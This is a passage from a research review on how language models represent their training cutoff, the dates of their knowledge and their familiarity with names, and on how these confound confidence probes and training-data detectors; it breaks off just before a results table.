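The test covered 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The tense-based year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, which finds the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense test's error to 0.75 years, even though it placed OLMo 2 7B's present in January 2029, five years too late.

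The boundary appears to come from ordinary word statistics. OLMo 2 was trained in two stages, on data that its developers published. The tense-based year of the 1-billion-parameter version was 2021 after stage one and 2023 after stage two. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each verb follows "In [year] there" in samples of the data. Based on these counts alone, the current year would be 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. A model can therefore acquire the boundary without any text that states when its training ends.

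To find where OLMo 2 7B encodes the boundary, they searched for one direction in the hidden state that controls tense. Let u be a direction of length 1. They ran a base prompt with one year and a source prompt with another, and replaced the base hidden state with

h_new = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u

This changes the hidden state only along u. If the base prompt contains 1960 and the source prompt 2040, the model should now continue with "is", "are" or "will". The search found such a direction at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. A random direction gave the right tense in 14% of cases, which is the share of test pairs that needed no change. The same search in a network with random weights had no success.

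This is causal evidence that the model uses the direction to choose a verb. But the test years ran from 1000 to 4000, so most were far from the cutoff, and the results do not show that the direction separates 2023 from 2025. In the early layers, the direction also seems to encode the size of any four-digit number. Taking the source value from a number in an arithmetic problem worked more than 90% of the time at several early layers, but only 35% of the time at layer 20. The experiment did not test whether the direction affects the probability the model gives an answer.

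The tense boundary also seems to appear only when the prompt states a year. van Adrichem and colleagues wrote 29 prompts that name an event without its date, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" (held in 2026). OLMo 2 preferred the past tense throughout, even for future events. Asking for the "most recent" Olympic host or Nobel laureate did not reveal the cutoff either. Base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff for only 4% of prompts and an outdated one for 81%.

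A forecasting question with a deadline, like the one about Ukraine's prime minister, gives the model a year to compare with its training cutoff. Nearly every post-cutoff question in Kazei's benchmark also names a year, and a probe can detect from early layers which side of the cutoff a question falls on. A question about the same event without a date might produce a different signal or none.

### The year a model declares

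Models also give a current year when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this declared year with ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year. Before instruction training, OLMo 2 1B gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After instruction training, it always gave 2023. The instruction data largely determined the declared year. When the researchers added 200 to every year in that data, the model gave 2223 instead.

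After normal training, the declared year and the tense-based year nearly agree, but they respond to different interventions. The researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 1B to take the current year from its instructions, then tried 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. The declared year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the tense-based year in 1.7%. The tense-based year never left the range from 2019 to 2030. They repeated the test on other models, with results that varied by family and size:

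| Model | Declared year matches the instruction | Tense-based year matches the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Editing the weights that link years to verbs had the opposite effect in OLMo 2 1B, moving the tense-based year to within six years of each target but leaving the declared year at 2022 or 2023. The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the network. Tense depended consistently on the tokens of the printed year, while the parts that mattered for the declared year changed with the prompt's wording.

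A model may therefore have no single signal for "after my cutoff", which makes it harder to rule out novelty as an explanation of a probe's scores. Each test can rule out only the kind of novelty it changes. If researchers tell a model that the year is 2030 and its confidence probe gives the same scores as before, the probe could still depend on the tense boundary, which the instruction may not have moved. If they instead remove the tense direction from the hidden states and the scores stay the same, the probe could still depend on the declared year or on the model not recognising the event.

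### When a model learned something

A model may not learn about things in the order they happened. To study learning order alone, *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about 16,000 famous people, with random strings in place of their names so that the model couldn't draw on earlier knowledge. Each person appeared in only one set, and the sets were otherwise alike, so the dates in the facts could not indicate when the model had learned them.

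They then asked the fine-tuned model questions of a kind absent from its training, such as what one of the strings means, and averaged the hidden states for each of the six sets to get c₁ to c₆. Along the direction c₁ − c₆, these averages lay in the exact order of training. Four separate runs with different strings and prompts gave roughly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction existed before the fine-tuning. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people excluded from the probe's training data.

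The direction reflects more than how recently the model trained on a set. Training on one of the earlier sets again moved that set's average to the "recent" end, but a set that the model saw 15 times instead of 5 also moved further in that direction. The order of the sets also survived 30 further rounds of training on all six mixed together, when every set was equally recent, although probe accuracy fell to about 63% (chance is 50%).

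In a model with two training stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell which stage an example came from only because the model was more confident about what it learned last. They computed seven statistics of the model's output at each token, including its highest score and its entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. They binned the examples by all seven statistics at once and discarded examples until each bin held equal numbers from both stages. If confidence were the whole explanation, a probe trained on this balanced data would have dropped to chance. Instead, it did about as well as a probe trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, except at two of the last ten token positions. A similar test with six statistics of the hidden states gave much the same result.

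They also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and balanced the data on how uncertain and varied the continuations were. The probe's performance then fell by several percentage points at most positions. Confidence therefore explains some of the signal, but most of the signal remains after balancing.

This result is only indirect evidence about confidence probes. It shows that a probe can detect learning order when measured confidence is the same. To show that a confidence probe isn't just detecting learning order, researchers would need to show that it still works when learning order is the same. The confidence statistics may also miss part of what the model represents, since the paper suggests that learning order and the difference between seen and unseen subjects might both reflect some notion of confidence.

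Partway through the model's training, sets it had not yet seen lay at the opposite end of this direction from the most recent set, with older sets in between. From the fourth stage on, this direction did not separate the oldest set from unseen ones, although another direction did. A probe that used the first direction could therefore give similar scores to partly forgotten old facts and to events after the cutoff, even though their dates are far apart.

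The main findings held for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached about 85% accuracy. All of these experiments fine-tuned models on artificial names, so it is unclear whether ordinary pretraining leaves a similar record. The model could report the stage of an unfamiliar string with about 80% accuracy, but only after further training on that task.

### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

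Models' answers can show whether they act on any of this information. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and told them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. The researchers checked the questions by hand to exclude any that were answerable before the news broke. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then divided the timeline into stretches with different average scores, adding a boundary only if it improved the fit by more than a penalty.

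The table compares the measured boundaries with the cutoff that each developer published and the one the model reported:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
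| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

All of these models except GPT-4o reported cutoff dates well before their knowledge finally ran out. Their refusals followed the measured boundary more closely than these dates did. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions between its two drops and 95% after the second, although it gave a cutoff date eight months before the second drop.

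Pęzik and colleagues note that instruction training can lead a model to decline questions past a declared date even when its pretraining data covered them. If a researcher counts those refusals as wrong answers, the date will predict correctness regardless of what the model knows. A simple split into "before" and "after" the cutoff would also treat nearly two years of Claude Sonnet 4's partial knowledge as ordinary pre-cutoff material, because its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that.

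When a model refuses to answer, we also can't see what it would have answered. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking the model to answer and say whether it knows the answer at the same time. The benchmark has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, every possible answer appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. To measure knowledge, the paper counts a numerical fact only if repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. Chance accuracy was about 27%.

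GPT-5 answered 76% of these controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it didn't. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a guess. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter as OpenAI's published cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for another seven quarters.

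Put together, these studies give several different boundaries for models in Meta's Llama 3 family:

| Measure | Model | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published cutoff | All four models below | December 2023 |
| First year to take the present or future tense | Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 1B and 3.2 3B | 2022 |
| Drops in accuracy on news | Llama 3.3 70B | February and September 2023 |
| End of knowledge of financial facts | Llama 3.3 70B | Mid-2021 |
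| End of claims to know financial facts | Llama 3.3 70B | Early 2023 |

A study might ask Llama 3.3 70B about US inflation in late 2022 and label the question "pre-cutoff" based on Meta's cutoff date. The model will often claim to know the answer, but its accuracy on such facts is near chance. If it has the same tense boundary as smaller Llama models, it also already treats 2022 as present or future. The study could then find a low confidence-probe score and conclude from the "pre-cutoff" label that novelty played no part.

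Models' claims to know a fact reflect more than its date. Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, using five-year blocks before 2021 and six-month blocks after it. Within these blocks, GPT-4o's accuracy was 39 percentage points higher on facts it claimed to know than on facts it didn't. The gap was 18 points for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A model that went only by the date would show almost no gap within such short periods. But GPT-5 denied knowing any of the facts after its boundary, so its claims didn't distinguish between questions in the period where forecasting takes place.

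An instruction about the date can also change how often a model claims to know an outcome without changing what it knows. When GPT-5 was told to assume it was the last day of the month before the figure in question, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3 70B's claims fell from 63% to zero with no loss of accuracy, although DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37% to 46%. The effect of such an instruction on a probe may depend on the probe's training target. Following the declared date should help a probe predict stated confidence but make it worse at predicting correct answers.

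## Evidence that models represent what is familiar to them

A question about an old event can also look new to a model if its subject is unfamiliar. Researchers have found signals of familiarity in hidden states at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. Familiarity differs from correctness, because a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong.

### Headlines from before and after training

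In an early experiment, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*) compared BBC headlines from 2020, which Llama 2 7B had probably seen in training, with headlines from 2024, after the model's release. They matched the two sets by length and by sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a sentence is about. Each prompt asked the model for more details about one headline. A small neural network, trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, identified the headline's year with about 80% accuracy.

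Ji and colleagues took this as evidence that hidden states show whether the model has seen a query in training. But they reported no text-only baseline for the headlines, so we can't tell how much of the 80% came from the words alone. Headlines about the same topics can still contain names and phrases typical of their year. If a classifier with no access to the model had also reached 80%, the result would show only that the headlines of 2020 and 2024 differ. Even if it had reached just 55%, the model's contribution could have been information about the headline's date, which Gurnee and Tegmark had already decoded from Llama 2's hidden states.

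A better control is to run the same text through models with different cutoffs. Elbadry and colleagues did this with their probe for facts that have changed since training. When a fact changed between two models' cutoffs, the probe almost always gave a higher score on the model with the earlier cutoff (97.5% to 99.8% of the time across twelve pairs of models). The wording can't explain this difference because both models received the same questions. If Ji and colleagues had run their headlines through a model trained on news from both years, a probe for familiarity should have lost its accuracy, while a probe for dates or wording should have kept it.

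Their second probe predicted whether Llama 2 would answer a prompt well or hallucinate (produce false or unsupported content). It averaged 84% accuracy across 15 kinds of task, from question answering to translation. An answer counted as good or bad only if three automatic metrics agreed, which probably made the task easier by leaving out borderline cases. Asking the model whether it could answer worked poorly, because its reply was nearly always yes.

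This probe did respond to unfamiliar names. When Ji and colleagues measured how much each word of a prompt affected the predicted risk, unfamiliar terms such as "amniotes" had a large effect. But the probe did not depend much on what Llama 2 in particular knew. Hidden states from a different model, Mistral 7B, predicted Llama 2's failures almost as well as Llama 2's own did:

| Task | Accuracy with Llama 2's hidden states | Accuracy with Mistral's hidden states |
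|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Summarisation | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Translation | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Dialogue | 74.2% | 72.6% |

Many of the same subjects are probably unfamiliar to both models, since their training data overlaps. Both models may also represent how hard a task is. In either case, most of the probe's accuracy came from something the models share, and only the remaining two to four points could reflect what is specific to Llama 2. The probe also transferred badly between tasks. After training on translation, it was right on only 37.5% of question-answering prompts.

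### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They looked for single features that represent familiarity, then changed those features to see what happened.

They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. For each feature, they calculated

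s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature with a score near 1 is active on almost all known names and almost no unknown ones. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names. The researchers then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of subject was highest, to avoid one that worked for films but failed for cities.

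In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar ones.

The labels are somewhat rough, because a model may recognise a name from one fact but fail to recall another, though dropping the names in between should have removed many of the doubtful cases. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) avoids this problem by asking an open question about each person instead of testing chosen facts.

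Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the features only detect improbable words, since the token that completes a famous film title is easier to predict from the words before it than one that completes an obscure title. But in ordinary web text, the features' activity was almost uncorrelated with the probability of the current token (correlations between 0 and 0.07 in three models).

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state:

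h_new = h + αd

The researchers increased the "unknown" or "known" feature in the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. With the "unknown" feature increased, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, far more than it did without the change. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Increasing the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the "known" feature was increased.

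These effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B the "known" feature did not reduce refusals at all. The changes made to the hidden state were also large, about twice its length. They show that the direction can control refusal, but not how much it affects refusal at its normal strength.

In these models, part of the mechanism is a set of attention heads that copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Increasing the "unknown" feature lowered this attention even for known names, so the model had less information about the subject when it answered.

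Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that differ between right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model refused to answer. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was active on text about undisclosed or undetermined matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation, so it seems closer to uncertainty than to familiarity. It predicted correctness much less accurately than the familiarity features predicted whether a name was known.

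### Familiar names and correct answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and correctness on the same names. The study used four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The names covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish, such as "Roman Lewandowicz" (the footballer Robert Lewandowski is on the famous list). The prompt asked for one sentence saying who or what the name was.

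Two of the measures needed no training. They describe how widely activity is spread over the neurons of a layer. If neuron i has activation a_i, its share of the total is

p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j²

The first measure is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p_i², and the second is their entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i. The first measure is 0.25 if four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, and 0.01 if 100 are equally active. Brzezinka expected a familiar name to produce more concentrated activity. The comparison was a linear probe on the hidden state.

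Brzezinka took the main measurements at the last token of the prompt rather than at the name, where an odd spelling could directly affect the activations. The better of the two spread measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every subject and at every model size. The probe's AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00.

Chance is above 0.5 in this study because Brzezinka reported the best layer's score and flipped scores below 0.5, so that 0.4 became 0.6. When the labels were shuffled and the whole selection repeated, 5% of runs scored above a cutoff of 0.70 to 0.74. The familiarity results are well above that range.

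Spelling could have explained part of the separation. Token count separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, although it was at chance for writers and musicians. But the spread measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well (0.97 to 1.00), even though both groups have ordinary Polish names. Obscure and invented athletes were harder to separate, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82 for the spread measures and 0.82 to 0.91 for the probe. A score that mainly tracks familiarity should behave this way, since the models know little about either group.

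Results from a second model family, Gemma 4, provide further evidence that the signal depends on a model's knowledge of a name and not on the name's fame in Poland. These models had less knowledge of Polish athletes and musicians, and the spread measures separated famous from invented names in those groups with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.87, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for cities and writers.

Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each famous athlete, and had Claude Opus 4.8 check them. Under the strict standard, a name counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed with no errors. The lenient standard also required five passes but forgave omissions and cut-off sentences. The table compares the familiarity probe with a probe trained to separate right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, using the lenient labels:

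| Model size | AUROC, famous or invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient | AUROC, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.76 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.71 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.93 |

The smallest model's hidden states separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but none of its answers about famous athletes were fully correct under the strict standard. It often identified the person and then added an achievement that never happened, such as a world championship for Lewandowski. Some answers failed the strict standard because they hit the length limit, but accuracy also rose steeply with model size under the lenient standard.

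The results for right and wrong answers are too unstable to establish a signal of correctness. For the 7B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 when a name needed five correct answers out of five, 0.90 when it needed four, and 0.77 when it needed three. The largest model's AUROC of 0.93 depends on nine athletes with errors, and Brzezinka considers it only suggestive. High values can easily arise by chance with 42 names and dozens of layers to choose from, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real signal.

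Brzezinka also grouped the five sampled answers by meaning and measured how much they disagreed, a method called semantic entropy. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 for the three larger models. These figures are not directly comparable with the results for the spread measures, because they cover all 126 athletes, while the spread measures were tested on separating right answers from wrong ones among the 42 famous athletes. Brzezinka nevertheless presents semantic entropy as succeeding where the spread measures failed.

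Familiarity alone would do at least as well on the larger set. Suppose a score is 1 for every famous athlete and 0 for everyone else, and that none of the 84 obscure and invented athletes counts as fully correct. For the 11B model, there are then 19 right cases and 107 wrong ones, of which 23 are famous. Each right case beats the 84 unfamiliar ones and ties with the 23 famous ones, so

AUROC = (84 + ½ × 23) / 107 = 0.89

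The same calculation gives 0.86 for the 7B model and 0.84 for the 4.5B model. All three figures are higher than those for semantic entropy, even though the score used here can't distinguish a right answer about a famous athlete from a wrong one. Semantic entropy may still detect errors about famous names, but a test that mixes familiar and unfamiliar names can't show that it does.

A familiarity probe also transfers well between subjects. When Brzezinka trained it on one group of names and tested it on another, the average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99. The largest drop, to 0.64, was between cities and athletes, whose prompts began differently ("What is" and "Who is"). When the prompts for both groups were worded the same way, a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly. A familiarity signal could therefore transfer from a confidence probe's training questions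 to forecasting questions on other subjects, but a change in wording from "Who is" to "Will X happen by" might disrupt it.

The Bielik models rarely acted on the signal, declining to answer twice and hedging once in 2,520 attempts, although a third of the names were invented. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B consistently declined for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. A probe could help models like Bielik abstain, but Brzezinka warns in a follow-up on graded familiarity that such a system would withhold more answers about little-known people and places.

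### Recall and truth

Errors about familiar subjects may be hard to detect because the model produces them in the same way as correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by dividing wrong answers into two types. They call an error an associated hallucination if a learned association with the subject produces it. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears with that city, although he was born in Honolulu. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the answer is an unassociated hallucination.

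To classify an error, they stopped the later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For original probabilities P, altered probabilities Q and their average M, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M). It is zero if the change has no effect. An error counted as associated if the divergence was above the average for correct answers, meaning that the answer depended strongly on the name.

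They put 12,293 questions to Llama 3 8B. It answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained probes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, using one type of error at a time. The table gives the AUROC for telling errors of each type from correct answers:

| Method | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
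| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views scored within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated errors, even though they use no information from the model. They are a reasonable stand-in for familiarity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models gave to each name. A probe that reaches 0.9 on a set of mostly obscure subjects may therefore be learning little more than how famous each subject is.

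An overall score can easily hide this. If one probe achieved both of the figures for the last token, its AUROC on all of Llama's errors in their natural proportions would be

(1,406 × 0.69 + 7,381 × 0.93) / 8,787 = 0.89

The probe would do poorly on many of the errors about well-known subjects. Among the least viewed subjects, 5% of answers were correct and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most viewed, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

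Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the two types. They chose associated errors for their dependence on the subject's name, so attention to the name would be expected to look the same for these errors and for correct answers. They acknowledge this, and found the same pattern when they altered the hidden states directly instead of blocking attention. An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so the probes detected some information about correctness, or about something correlated with it. The answer to the title's question is therefore less negative than the paper's conclusion suggests, at least for hidden states at the last token.

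Training Llama to refuse produced the same division. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors worked badly even for questions that led to those errors, where the model refused only 33%.

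These results show limits in how well probes measure truth, but they are less informative about how well probes measure credence. If a model gives Chicago a high probability as Obama's birthplace, an accurate probe of its credence should give that wrong answer a high score. Cheang and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were concentrated on a few answers both when it was right and when it made an associated error. A probe that fails to separate these two cases could therefore be measuring either the model's credence or its familiarity with the subject. Distinguishing the two requires questions about familiar subjects whose answers the model is unsure of.

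### Familiar fictions and invented statements

Statements about fictional places also separate familiarity from truth. "Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from a well-known cartoon, so a model has probably seen the claim many times, but no such city exists. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared such statements with invented ones like "Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They gave the invented names letter patterns similar to those of real or fictional names. The 21 models they tested judged statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

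The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then trained it again with either the fictional or the invented statements relabelled as true, and checked which real truths it no longer classified as true. Their measure is

retraction rate = (truths accepted before but not after) / (truths accepted before)

A parallel test used prompts instead of probes. In the prompts, 100 fictional or invented statements came before a true one, and the model had to say whether the last statement was true, false or neither.

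For cities, the invented statements led the median model to retract just over half of the truths it had accepted, while the fictional ones led it to retract 17% to 27%. For word meanings, it retracted 49% to 67% with invented statements and 29% to 34% with fictional ones. The probes changed much less, with retraction rates below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Invented statements did not always affect the probes more than fictional ones did.

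The large effect in the prompts may not reflect a change of belief, because a model that has just read 100 statements about places that don't exist may be more inclined to choose "neither", which the researchers counted as a retraction. Retraining a probe with different labels doesn't change the model, so the small effect there mainly shows that the probe's boundary around true statements stays in place. The study gives good evidence that unfamiliar material affects a model's answers more than familiar fiction does, but only weak evidence about how the model's hidden states encode familiarity.

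Dies and colleagues measured how familiar each kind of statement was to models by the probability the models gave to its final words. True statements had the highest probability, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. False statements about real places were thus more familiar than fictional statements that are correct within their story. A confidence probe could therefore separate true statements from invented ones by their familiarity, without distinguishing truth from falsehood.

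### Obscure old facts and future events about famous people

Cheang and colleagues' measurements suggest why an obscure old fact and a recent event can look alike in the hidden states. When a model recognises a subject, its attention heads copy information about that subject to the last token of the prompt. The hidden states of different questions then become less similar. By layer 25 of Llama 3 8B, the average cosine similarity between them (1 means they point the same way) had fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors. For unassociated errors, it fell only to 0.5. When the model has little information about the subject, the questions' shared wording has more influence on the hidden state.

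Their questions all concerned existing facts, but the same should apply to a subject that appeared after the training cutoff, because the model has no information to copy in either case. A probe that responds to this lack of information would give low scores to both a minor athlete of the 1950s and one who turned professional last month.

Ferrando and colleagues tried their features on 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs:

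| Model | "Known" feature active | "Unknown" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The researchers selected the "unknown" feature using songs, films, cities and players that the models couldn't describe, without regard to the training cutoff. The feature was active on most of the new songs but missed 24% to 47% of them, so it responds to some old subjects and some new ones. Titles often reuse common phrases or the names of older songs, which may make them look familiar, and the researchers concede that some titles may have been in the training data.

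Questions that test a model's knowledge can also make unfamiliar facts look like facts from after its cutoff. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) needed facts that a model did not know, and at first treated them as facts from after its cutoff. The model answered none of 324 questions about drug approvals from 2024 to 2026 correctly, compared with 53% of questions about household drugs such as Tylenol, which suggested a boundary in time. But it also failed all 14 questions about Rocket Lab's space missions from before 2024 and all 35 about later ones. It could not name any of five winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics going back to 2016, including Andrew Wiles. The paper now describes the facts only as absent from the model. These results concern the model's answers, not its hidden states, but the output of a confidence probe trained on the drug questions could likewise reflect either whether the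 facts came after the cutoff or whether they were familiar to the model.

The opposite case is a future event involving a famous person or organisation. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, whose training data ends in September 2022, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. The club is familiar and the model can easily recall a coach for it, so the name gives no indication that the answer may be out of date. When they asked about NK Lokomotiva, a much less famous Croatian club, the model named someone who had never coached it.

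Both questions are post-cutoff and both answers are wrong, but the hidden states differ. A probe trained to separate outdated answers from made-up ones reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 across six models. Familiarity may explain much of this difference, although Elbadry and colleagues did not match the clubs and companies for fame. Standard uncertainty measures and truth probes were near chance (0.49 to 0.57) at detecting whether a fact had changed since training. A confidence probe that relied on familiarity would probably score the Paris Saint-Germain answer higher. The year in each question may still mark the question as new, through the tense boundary that van Adrichem and colleagues found.

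Familiarity with one part of a question can also affect how a model treats the rest of it. *HalluLens* (2025) asked models about invented businesses and events in real places. The models were most likely to make up an answer rather than refuse when the place was moderately well known. The paper suggests that models have learned enough about very famous places to reject an invented business, and can detect that they have learned little about very obscure ones. A forecasting question may likewise combine a familiar country with an unfamiliar candidate, and it is unclear which would affect a probe's score more at the end of the prompt.

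Date and familiarity can therefore vary separately:

| Question | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Who coached Paris Saint-Germain in 2019? | Before the cutoff | Familiar |
| Who won the Abel Prize in 2016? | Before the cutoff | Often unfamiliar |
| Who will coach Paris Saint-Germain in 2030? | After the cutoff | Familiar |
| Which new company will launch a rocket first in 2030? | After the cutoff | Unfamiliar |

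A test set with only the first and last kinds of question can't show whether a probe responds to the date or to the subject. Controlling for this requires both obscure questions from before the cutoff, like the second, and questions like the third.

All four kinds together would not isolate credence without pairs of questions that are equally new and equally familiar but have different credences, such as whether Paris Saint-Germain will play in France's top division next season and whether it will win the Champions League.

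## Detectors of training data that turned out to measure dates

Membership inference means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. Writers want to know whether a company trained on their books, and researchers want to know whether benchmark questions leaked into training. Texts in the training data are called "members" and all others "non-members". In 2023 and 2024, many researchers tested their detectors on old members and new non-members, so a detector could score well just by telling old text from new.

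### One label for membership and date

Most developers don't publish their training data, so it is hard to find texts that a model has certainly not seen. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) solved this with dates. Its benchmark, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia pages about events. The members are 394 pages from before 2017, which were probably in the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training. The non-members are 394 pages created after 1 January 2023, which no model released before then can have seen. Shi and colleagues considered this guarantee a strength, but the use of dates also makes every member at least six years older than every non-member.

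Their detector, Min-K% Prob, looks for words that surprise the model. It takes the least likely 20% of a text's tokens and averages their log-probabilities:

score(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only those least likely tokens, and E is their number (about six in a 32-token excerpt). A high score means that even the most surprising tokens were fairly predictable, which suggests that the model has seen the text. The average AUROC on WikiMIA was 0.72 across five models, higher than that of any earlier method.

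A page about a storm in 2024 will get a low score because it contains a storm name and a year that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. A page about a storm in 2012 will get a higher score even if that page was not in the training data, because other reports of the storm were. The detector can therefore separate the two groups even if the model has not memorized any particular text.

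The same problem affected a test on books. Shi and colleagues compared excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised with excerpts from 50 books first published in 2023, and reached an AUROC of 0.88 on GPT-3. They used this comparison to set a threshold, then applied it to 100 copyrighted books from the Books3 collection. In nearly 90% of these books, the detector flagged more than half of the excerpts. If the threshold partly separates older prose from newer, it would also flag old books that were not in GPT-3's training data.

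### Comparing texts from the same period

Some models do have public training data. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which has a held-out test portion from the same sources and period. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five detectors on these models, using the training portion as members and the test portion as non-members. No detector had an AUROC above 0.6 on any Pythia model, except on computer code from GitHub.

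They then kept the Wikipedia members, which date from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The scores rose for every detector. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters:

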